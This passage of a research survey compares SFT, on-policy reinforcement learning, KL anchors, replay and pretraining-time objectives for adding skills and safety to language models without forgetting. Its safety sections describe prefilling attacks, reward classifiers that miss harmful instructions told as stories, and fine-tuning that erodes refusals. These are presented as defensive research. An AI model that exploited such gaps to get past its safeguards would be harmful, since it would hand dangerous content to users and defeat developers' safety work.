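In the concurrent paper *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also concluded that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and distance. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

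Their ordinary SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama learned Countdown this way, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing.

GRPO normally included a KL penalty with β = 0.05 in these experiments. Removing the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when the Llama models learned instruction following. Replacing GRPO with an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm led to less learning but similarly little forgetting in most cases.

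A model's own answers did not help if they were out of date. "Self-SFT", which used correct answers sampled once from the starting model, still caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting and took less compute than sampling at every step.

For their two smallest models, Chen and colleagues reported the forward KL from the starting model and the average drop on other tasks. Each cell below lists the KL, then the drop in percentage points.

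| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on the larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
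| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO always stayed closest to its starting point and forgot least, as the law predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model further from its starting point forgot less in four of the six rows. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

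Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because KL is much higher on Countdown. But this difference between tasks also makes it hard to set a safe limit on KL. Qwen's KL from the reference reached 34.9 nats when it learned Countdown with GRPO, and it lost almost nothing. With Self-SFT on knowledge questions, it lost 14 points at a KL of only 3.0 nats.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the direction of KL, which is forward for SFT and reverse for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The textbook intuition about clusters would suggest that training with reverse KL causes more forgetting.

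They simulated this with bell curves. The target had two, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model had a single curve that had to stretch or move, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had two curves, forward KL took probability from the old one to cover the new target and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL moved the second curve into place and left the first nearly untouched, though reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far away.

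*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which old and new outputs never overlap. If the training data contains only new outputs, the best solution under forward KL gives the old ones zero probability, however well the model had learned them. The paper's formula implies that if a share α of the data is old, the old outputs keep a share α of the probability. Joint training and replay would both prevent the collapse, because they include old data.

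In these models, old and new behaviour are competing answers to a single prompt. That fits a new refusal that replaces an old answer, but it fits mathematics and drawer-opening less well, since those abilities have their own prompts and lose accuracy only because training changed shared weights.

### Replications and counterexamples

Later work has partly confirmed both findings. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models learned school mathematics under a wide range of settings, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew. The drop was smaller in larger models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot policies learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, and severe forgetting when they learned by SFT instead.

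The most direct challenge comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which retuned SFT in the case where Chen and colleagues had found its worst forgetting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama learning general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, a similar change lowered the new-task score by 1 point and reduced the loss on old tasks by 9 points.

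They then compared tuned SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model, shown an example solution, acts as teacher to a copy that hasn't seen it. They chose each method's settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains and losses in percentage points were:

| New task | SFT: gained / lost | Self-distillation: gained / lost |
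|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On-policy training kept an advantage in law. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues had also swept learning rates and batch sizes, so poor tuning does not obviously explain their results, and the disagreement about chemistry remains unresolved.

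In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to imitate a larger teacher. They independently varied whose text the student trained on, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. In the main Llama experiments, average accuracy on old benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the text made little difference to this accuracy, but training on their own (on-policy) text did help students solve harder versions of Countdown.

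This result weakens the claim about on-policy data more than the claim about distance. With a fixed teacher, both kinds of text train the student towards the same target, so it cannot reach a solution closer to its starting point, as it can when a reward accepts many answers. A high learning rate may still cause forgetting by moving the student further from that point.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught chat models new facts from documents and compared KL on those documents with how much performance declined in mathematics and instruction following. The correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55 across two models and two sets of documents. All four correlations were positive for synthetic news, but three of the four were negative for biomedical text, which caused less forgetting. Each correlation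 rests on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the law.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL does not fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than reinforcement learning did.

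### Measuring distance on the old prompts

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers usually measure KL on the wrong prompts. Pinsker's inequality limits how much performance on an old task can drop only through KL measured on that task's own prompts. KL on the new task's prompts can substitute for it only when the two tasks are similar.

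They also suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because the models might have seen similar data in pretraining. So they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent and less familiar tasks in sequence, from navigation to financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task right after the model learned it and again at the end of the sequence.

| Training | Straight after learning | At the end |
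|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| GSPO with a penalty on selected weights | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused about half as much forgetting as SFT, but the average loss of 11 points is still serious. The ordinary KL penalty helped somewhat on this model, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. Their method, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, nearly stopped the forgetting and kept KL on old prompts much lower. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead had almost no effect.

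InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation despite on-policy training and a KL penalty on customers' prompts, which fits this argument. KL on the new task takes little compute to measure and is therefore a useful warning when comparing runs of the same recipe, but it cannot establish that the model has kept its old behaviour.

### Credit for the anchor

In most of these experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities without any KL penalty. When anchored reinforcement learning preserves more than supervised joint training, some or all of the advantage may therefore come from the on-policy data. To measure the anchor's contribution, a developer needs an otherwise identical run with β set to zero. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the reverse case by adding a KL penalty to SFT, with uneven results. After training on the synthetic news, the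 penalty restored almost all of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's lost mathematical ability but little of the 7-billion-parameter version's.

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both start with a trained model and compare ways of changing it, so neither tests joint training from the start. The ParityMNIST network first learned digits and clothes together, but every method then trained it on digits alone. The forgetting law is also hard to apply to joint training, because a jointly trained model has no earlier version from which to measure distance. A fair test would include the new task's data in one model's pretraining, teach the same task on-policy to another model after pretraining, and compare their old abilities once both perform equally well on the new task.

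## Adding knowledge or a skill: in pretraining or afterwards

The case for anchoring depends on some policy near the reference doing well at the new goal. That is most doubtful when the reference barely knows the subject. A model pretrained on web pages has seen very little music notation, and learning to predict it may take large changes to the weights. Two studies from March 2026 examine whether such material should go into pretraining instead. They compare timing and data but don't test a KL anchor, so they provide no direct evidence about anchoring.

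### Specialised data from the first step

For *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, researchers at the data company DatologyAI pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, they mixed a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens, on chemistry, music or mathematical proofs, into the general text from the first step. It made up 0.1% to 5% of all tokens, and at 5% the model went through it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised data alone, including those that had already seen it in pretraining, and stopped when the loss on held-out examples began to rise.

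| Subject | Fall in loss on the subject | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

A 2% fall in loss can represent a lot of pretraining. On music, the model with early exposure needed about 114 billion tokens to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached after 200 billion. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice mathematics test and up to 4 on a music theory test. The last column compares the small model with an ordinary one three times its size, and the small model did better only on proofs.

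The models with early exposure saw the specialised data far more often, but the comparison is still fair because extra passes would not have helped the others. In fine-tuning, held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes. During pretraining, the general text in every batch seems to keep the model from memorising the specialised examples. A model that had already seen the music data 33 times still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time.

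Early exposure also reduced forgetting. When specialised data made up 5% or less of pretraining, it hardly changed the loss on general text at the end of pretraining, though a 10% share raised it noticeably. The models diverged during fine-tuning, and in chemistry those with a larger early share finished with lower loss on both chemistry and general text. But fine-tuning in this main comparison used neither replay nor an anchor, so early exposure was compared with the form of late training that protects least against forgetting.

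### Why a closer start forgets less

The DatologyAI team's explanation is that a model which already knows something of the subject needs less fine-tuning, and so its weights change less. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, derive a bound that expresses this. They add up the effect of every fine-tuning step on the old loss, with a correction for curvature:

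$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_k g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}\;+\;S\,\eta\,\big[L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{new}}^{*}\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $L_{\text{new}}^{*}$ is the lowest possible new loss and $S$ limits how quickly the old loss's gradient can change. The bracket is the distance still to cover on the new task. Early exposure shrinks it. The first term is the familiar conflict between gradients, and a closer start need not reduce that.

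In their experiments, starting closer to the new task helped with that task for both mathematics and code, but helped with the old task mainly for mathematics. They pretrained models on web text, replaced part of it with specialised data for the rest of the run, then fine-tuned on a related task. For the billion-parameter model, adding 12% mathematics from about a third of the way through lowered the loss on school mathematics after fine-tuning from 0.942 to 0.851. The loss on web text also fell, from 3.134 to 3.018. Adding 20% code lowered the loss on Python by more, from 2.174 to 1.888, but barely changed the loss on web text, which went from 3.075 to 3.070.

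Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, offer a different mechanism that is more directly relevant to anchors. They analyse a two-layer linear network where each feature's strength is the product of two weights, $w=ab$. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and vice versa, so neither weight can change if both are zero.

In the model, some features matter only for the new task. Pretraining on old data alone never develops them, and later training cannot develop them from zero, so it has to lower the new loss by altering features that the old task also uses. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the new task, a new-task feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. The network learns the feature if $\alpha\beta$ exceeds a threshold, so a small share is enough when $\beta$ is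 large.

In this model, an anchor on the old task would protect the shared features, but the network can only learn the new task by changing them. Weakening the anchor enough to allow that learning would also allow damage to the old task. Real networks are nonlinear and their unused features are not exactly zero, so this conclusion will hold less strictly in practice. The third premise could still fail in this way, even in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

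### When a late start wins

DatologyAI's advice to add specialised data as early as possible does not always hold for small datasets. The team repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure helped at every size. From 120 billion onwards, the benefit shrank for the two smaller sets, and early exposure sometimes made results worse.

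To test a late start, they then took an ordinary model after 180 billion tokens and trained it on 20 billion more, of which 1% was music. With the 30-million-token set, this beat early exposure at every share they had tried, but the model still overfitted with the 3-million-token set.

Excessive repetition, the team's explanation, can't fully account for this result. The late start used 1% of 20 billion tokens, or 200 million, which is about seven passes through the 30-million-token set. It also did better than the run that used a 0.1% share over the full 200 billion tokens, which is the same amount of music. So at the same number of passes, concentrating the music near the end worked better than spreading it thinly. This agrees with the translation results for Romanian and Hindi, where scarce data also helped more when added late.

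The best share also depends on the length of pretraining. For the full music set, 10% was best in runs under 30 billion tokens and 2% to 5% at 200 billion. The team fitted the held-out loss after $T$ tokens as

$$L_{\text{test}}(T)=A\,T^{-a}+C+B\,T^{b},\qquad 0<b<1$$

The first two terms describe the loss on the training examples, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between training and held-out loss, which keeps growing as the model repeats the data. All the coefficients except $A$ vary with the share. When fitted to runs with shares up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% run would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer could therefore choose the weight of the new goal from a few pilot runs instead of a full sweep.

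Adding new data early also helps more when it is less like the old data. The DatologyAI team pretrained small models on English with different amounts of Japanese and taught them to translate from English to Japanese. As the share of ordinary Japanese text fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of adding translations early rose from about 2% to 5%. Predicting the benefit for a new subject is harder. Standard measures of text similarity could not correctly rank chemistry, music and proofs by benefit. Only the loss of an ordinary model after fine-tuning on the subject ranked them correctly, so the developer has to try the late method first to learn how much the early one might help.

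In most of these comparisons, the models that saw the new data early also saw more of it in total. Feng and colleagues removed that difference by training 135-million-parameter models on the same music data exactly once, varying the share seen in pretraining from none to all and leaving the rest for afterwards. Saving all of it for the end gave the lowest loss on music straight after training. But when they then fine-tuned the models on chemistry, those that had seen some music in pretraining retained more of what they had learned about it. A developer who tests models only straight after training would therefore save all the new data for the end, even though the new skill is then easier to lose in later fine-tuning.

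### How much replay recovers

A developer who starts from someone else's model cannot change its pretraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, by Kotha and Liang, measures how much of the benefit is still available after pretraining. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens. Only 4 million tokens of target data were available, so the models saw them repeatedly. The targets were instruction following, mathematics and code.

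They measured data efficiency, where a gain of 2× means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same target loss. They tested two kinds of late training. In fine-tuning, the target data has its own stage, with a fresh learning-rate schedule. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the target data comes at the end of the original run, and the learning rate stays high until the last tenth.

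| Target | Fine-tuning: replay | Midtraining: replay | Midtraining: replay and some target data early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Mathematics | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

Each gain is relative to the same kind of training without replay and with all target data at the end. Replaying old text made the models better at the new task, which is surprising because developers normally use replay only to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang suggest this happens because replay may soften a spike in loss when fine-tuning begins and because it reduces overfitting to a small dataset.

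Replay alone produced 46% of the best gain in instruction following, 67% in mathematics and 100% in code, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replay stopped helping when three quarters of the code was already in pretraining. Early data and replay can therefore partly substitute for each other, at least for performance on the new task.

The code result fits poorly with *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Code was the target furthest from the general text, which had been filtered to exclude it, so it should have gained most from early exposure, but it gained nothing beyond what replay provided. The tiny dataset may be part of the reason, but the other two targets had equally small datasets and did benefit.

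Choosing midtraining over fine-tuning mattered more than replay or early data. Without replay, midtraining was 2.8 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning for instruction following, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. Kotha and Liang recommend that developers release models from before the final drop in the learning rate, because these are better starting points for new goals.

They also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using public datasets in place of Meta's unreleased training data. On a test of navigating websites, fine-tuning alone reached 32.9% accuracy, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5 points. When they trained a model on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying English web text raised accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2 points. Both gains are the best from several replay shares, and they measure the new skill,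 not how much old behaviour survived.

The DatologyAI team added replay to their own fine-tuning on music, at 10% and 20% of the data. Replay slowed overfitting and helped the ordinary model, but the model with early exposure and no replay still had a clearly lower loss on music than the ordinary model with 10% replay. These results suggest that replay partly makes up for a late start, by an amount that depends on the subject.

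Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained larger models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on legal or German text. More replay reduced forgetting but slowed learning of the new material. These results conflict less with Kotha and Liang's than they appear to, because Kotha and Liang kept the amount of target training fixed and took the replay steps out of pretraining, whereas Thede and colleagues fixed the length of the new training, so every replayed example displaced a new one.

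Like anchored training, their remedy uses a frozen copy of the old model, but it uses the copy to choose training examples. For each piece of old text, they measure how much the current model has forgotten by subtracting the frozen model's loss from the current model's loss. For new text, they measure how much remains to be learned by subtracting the loss of a specialist model, trained only on that material, from the current model's loss. At each step they train on the highest-scoring half of the candidates, old or new. Replay of old text starts near zero and grows as the model begins to forget.

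On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as with a fixed 10% of replay, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. Its average score on old benchmarks dropped by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method needs the specialist model first and extra computation to score the candidates, but it avoids a sweep over replay shares.

### What early introduction costs

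For a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, introducing the specialised text early takes almost no extra compute, since it only replaces a few per cent of the general text. If the goal comes up later, repeating a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens takes about 130 times as many tokens as fine-tuning with five passes through a 300-million-token dataset. A KL anchor computed on the same text would add roughly a third to the fine-tuning compute, because the frozen model has to run alongside.

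The DatologyAI team argues that this comparison leaves out the cost of serving the model. Pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model costs more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model costs less to run. They estimate that the smaller model becomes cheaper overall after about a trillion tokens of use.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of the break-even point. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the small model takes $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations. Running a model takes about two per parameter per token, so the small model saves $4\times10^{9}$ operations on each token. Dividing the pretraining total by the saving per token gives 300 billion tokens, about a third of the team's estimate, so the break-even point depends a good deal on assumptions about hardware and prices.

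The argument also requires the small model to be as good as the large one, which was true only for proofs. The 3-billion-parameter model in the experiment was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens. Developers often train open models of that size on trillions, so a company choosing between the two options would be comparing against a stronger model than the experiment did, especially in general ability.

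### Adding an anchor to the comparison

The closest either March study comes to testing an anchor is a toy problem that Kotha and Liang use to explain overfitting. A linear model with 400 parameters learns an old task from plentiful data, then a related task from a few noisy examples. With both methods tuned to their best settings, the simplest weight anchor, a penalty on squared distance from the old solution, beat replay. This makes sense here because replayed examples also pull the model towards the old solution, but add noise of their own. Kotha and Liang then looked for the same benefit in language models by tuning weight decay, which did little. This was not a test of an anchor, because weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

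Song, Zhang and colleagues compared a KL penalty with mixed-in data in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (October 2026). They pretrained a model with 760 million parameters on 355 billion tokens, then on 18 billion tokens of selected web text, mathematics and code. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with or without more of the selected text mixed in. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the change in loss on held-out selected text.

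| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Science questions (SciQ) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 12.2 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 24.8 | 20.3 | 50.2 | 37.1 | +0.074 |
| Extra text first, then reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 20.6 | 53.0 | 37.5 | +0.047 |
| 0.5% extra text throughout | 24.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | 40.0 | −0.087 |
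| 2% extra text throughout | 24.0 | 15.4 | 67.0 | 40.7 | −0.127 |
| 2% at first, falling to zero by halfway | 24.8 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 40.1 | −0.063 |

In the anchored runs, Song and colleagues penalised the model for departing from its state before reinforcement learning. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in loss on the selected text, but the strongest also substantially reduced mathematical accuracy. No penalty they tried matched mixing on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and held-out loss all at once.

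This is evidence for mixing as a recipe, but weaker evidence that mixing preserves more than an anchor does. The mixed-in text taught the model new things, lowering its loss on such text below the starting level and raising its science score by up to 16 points. An anchor only rewards the model for staying as it was, so it offers no comparable way to improve. On preservation alone, a fair target for the anchor would be no change in loss, without worse results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also happened to improve coding by almost 4 points, but mixing in extra text at a constant share of 0.5% or more eliminated that gain. Stopping the extra text halfway recovered over half of it.

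The experiment compares an anchor with replay, both used after pretraining. Song and colleagues lacked the compute to test early introduction on this model, but they did mix reasoning puzzles into the last part of pretraining for a smaller model with 124 million parameters. Its general abilities stayed close to those of a model trained without puzzles, whereas teaching the puzzles in a separate stage reduced general abilities, even at the best of six settings. The separate stage had no anchor, so there is still no direct comparison of anchored training and early introduction for knowledge and skills.

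## Safety objectives in pretraining compared with safety training afterwards

Anchored training works poorly for a new skill when the reference policy can barely perform it. Safety goals usually pose the opposite problem, because the reference policy already does what the developer wants to stop. A model pretrained on the open web has learned to continue insults, leak email addresses and write out dangerous instructions. An anchor penalises the model for losing these behaviours as well as useful ones.

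### What an anchor leaves in place

Under the anchored formula, any answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model still has a nonzero probability at the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. However, language models do not produce exact zeros.

The remaining probability can still be negligible. With β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 otherwise, if the reference model gives instructions for a nerve agent 99% of the time, the trained model would give them about once in five million answers.

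The old behaviour survives more fully inside an answer that has already begun. Write an answer as an opening $a$ followed by a continuation $b$. The optimum for the continuation is

$$\pi^*(b\,|\,a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\,|\,a)\,e^{r(a,b)/\beta}}{\sum_{b'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b'\,|\,a)\,e^{r(a,b')/\beta}}$$

If the model's opening agrees to give the instructions and every continuation gets the same low reward, the exponentials cancel and $\pi^*(b\,|\,a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\,|\,a)$. Safety training has made the opening rare, but the model continues it exactly as it did before. Anyone who can write the first words of the model's answer (a *prefilling attack*) can therefore get the reference policy's continuations. To prevent this, the reward has to favour continuations that break off and refuse, and the model has to produce enough of them for training to reinforce.

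An anchor also preserves behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise. For example, if the classifier that scores answers penalises harmful instructions stated plainly but gives full marks to those told as a story, the anchor preserves any tendency the original model had to give them as a story.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0004 |
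| Instructions told as a story | 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The story stays nine times as likely as a refusal, so nearly all the probability taken from plain instructions goes to the story. Removing the anchor would not fix this, because reinforcement learning without an anchor tends to favour the more common of two equally rewarded answers even more. Joint training with the same classifier would not fix it either, because it would leave the stories in the pretraining data.

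Trained networks behave roughly as the formula predicts. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on simulated sequences for which they could calculate the optimum exactly. With β at 0.04 or more, the networks closely reproduced the reference's preferences among equally rewarded outputs. Without an anchor, the networks often stopped acting on information that the reward ignored, but it usually remained readable in their activations. Only very long training with strong weight decay erased it. Unanchored safety training may therefore change what a model does while leaving much of what it learned in pretraining intact.

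### Labels throughout pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of putting safety goals into pretraining, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using either the standard loss or one of five objectives that also took account of a score for each sentence or line of code. The three goals were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information and follow PEP8, a style guide for Python. Automatic tools produced the scores, although the paper's title refers to human preferences.

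The most successful objective was *conditional training*. It puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence $x_i$, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The model then learns to predict the markers $c_i$ along with the text:

$$L(\theta)=-\ln\pi_\theta(c_1,x_1,c_2,x_2,\ldots)$$

The developer supplies the "good" marker when generating text, so the model can learn grammar and facts from toxic sentences without imitating them by default. But it still learns how to write toxic sentences, and anyone who can supply the "bad" marker can ask for them.

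Filtering drops documents with poor average scores and repeats the rest to fill the token budget. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences. The other two objectives weight each sentence by its score. Reward-weighted regression, the simpler of the two, uses the weight $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the sentence's reward. Its optimum is the distribution of web text multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, which is the anchored formula with web text as the reference.

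Conditional training lowered the average toxicity classifier score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Reward-weighted regression improved the score only slightly and lost a lot of capability. Its reward ranged from −1 for certainly toxic text to 0 for clean text. Korbak and colleagues used β = 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of the weight of a clean one. This weak setting may explain the poor result more than the form of the objective does.

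Conditional training did little harm to capability in ordinary language. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, against 72.1 with the standard loss in both cases. Both conditional models were slightly better than the standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training did worse than the standard loss at solving programming problems, and only filtering matched the standard loss when models had 100 attempts per problem.

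To test later training, Korbak and colleagues took standard models from halfway or about 90% of the way through pretraining and trained them with each of the five objectives on the remaining tokens, keeping the data order and batches the same. They give the length of the shorter fine-tuning run as 300 million tokens in some places, 330 million in others, and once as 3.3 billion, which would be the whole budget. The correct figure is probably 330 million, since 10% of the 3.32-billion-token budget is 332 million.

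On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it only in the second half, and 0.0023 with it only in the last tenth. Conditional training throughout also made the model more resistant to hostile prompts. Another language model wrote prompts to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. After all ten rounds, the conditionally pretrained model scored about as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

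In this comparison, the amount of labelled training varies along with its timing. A model with labels throughout sees ten times as many labelled tokens as one with labels only in the last tenth. The models that got labels late also had to learn two new markers, which worsened both their behaviour and their capability for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run.

None of the published fine-tuning runs had an anchor. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The study is therefore good evidence that labels throughout pretraining work better than late, unanchored training at this scale, but it gives almost no information about whether late training with a well-tuned anchor could do as well.

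### Rewriting the unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and changed the pretraining text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a language model rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 to add context about the dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and used these refusals to make educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

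The researchers then gave every model the same kind of fine-tuning on chats, including safety examples, so the baseline represents ordinary safety training after pretraining. To test how well the safety lasted, they fine-tuned each model again on harmless school mathematics and measured *attack success*, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. Capability is the average score on nine standard tests after pretraining.

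| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added too | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education added too | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With warning tags and special decoding too | about 8% | – |

Before the models were trained on mathematics, Maini and colleagues found attack success near zero for all of them. But they also say the baseline's rate later rose almost fourfold, which would imply that it started nearer 10%. In tests before any chat training, the standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one completed 11%.

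Their main result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from both training and a special way of generating text. During pretraining, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several partial answers at once. At each step it calculates how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next in each answer, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and continues with the most probable answers among the rest. The new training text alone accounts for 18.8 of the 30.4 points. The tags and SafeBeam account for the other 11.6, which a developer would lose by switching to ordinary decoding.

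Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%. But that model had standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, and the difference cannot all be due to when the tags were added.

A model trained only on safe pages was easier to attack than one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues say this happened because the model never saw unsafe material and so never learned how to respond to it. *Joint training for safety* therefore covers quite different methods, and one of them, removing bad data, can work less well than leaving the data in and training for safety afterwards.

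The models have similar average scores on capability tests, though the tests are not very sensitive. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and around 20% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the full set of new text lowered the score from 35.2% to 33.3%.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, repeated the robustness test on the released model, SafeLM. After the same safety training and then training on mathematics, attack success rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size. SafeLM was also much less capable, averaging 27.4% on four tests against SmolLM2's 48.0%. The safety data may not have caused this gap, because SmolLM2 is another developer's released model, not the raw-text baseline that Maini and colleagues trained.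 The capability gap also makes the safety result harder to interpret, because a weak model may simply be unable to produce harmful instructions.

### The same method early and late

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, made a closer comparison by using the same method at different stages of training. They divided text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each. One model was trained on these verdicts only in post-training, and the other in pretraining as well. Both learned to check their own text as they generated it and to stop when it became unsafe.

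At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with early verdicts caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model that learned the habit in post-training alone, but it raised a few more false alarms. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on mathematics. When they were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the habit practised in pretraining lasted longer than the one learned only in post-training, which quickly disappeared.

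A model that checks itself every hundred words can also stop a prefilled answer, meaning one that someone else began. The early-verdict model resisted prefilling attacks better than both the standard model and SafeLM. The late-verdict model resisted them less well, mostly because it misclassified unsafe text as safe.

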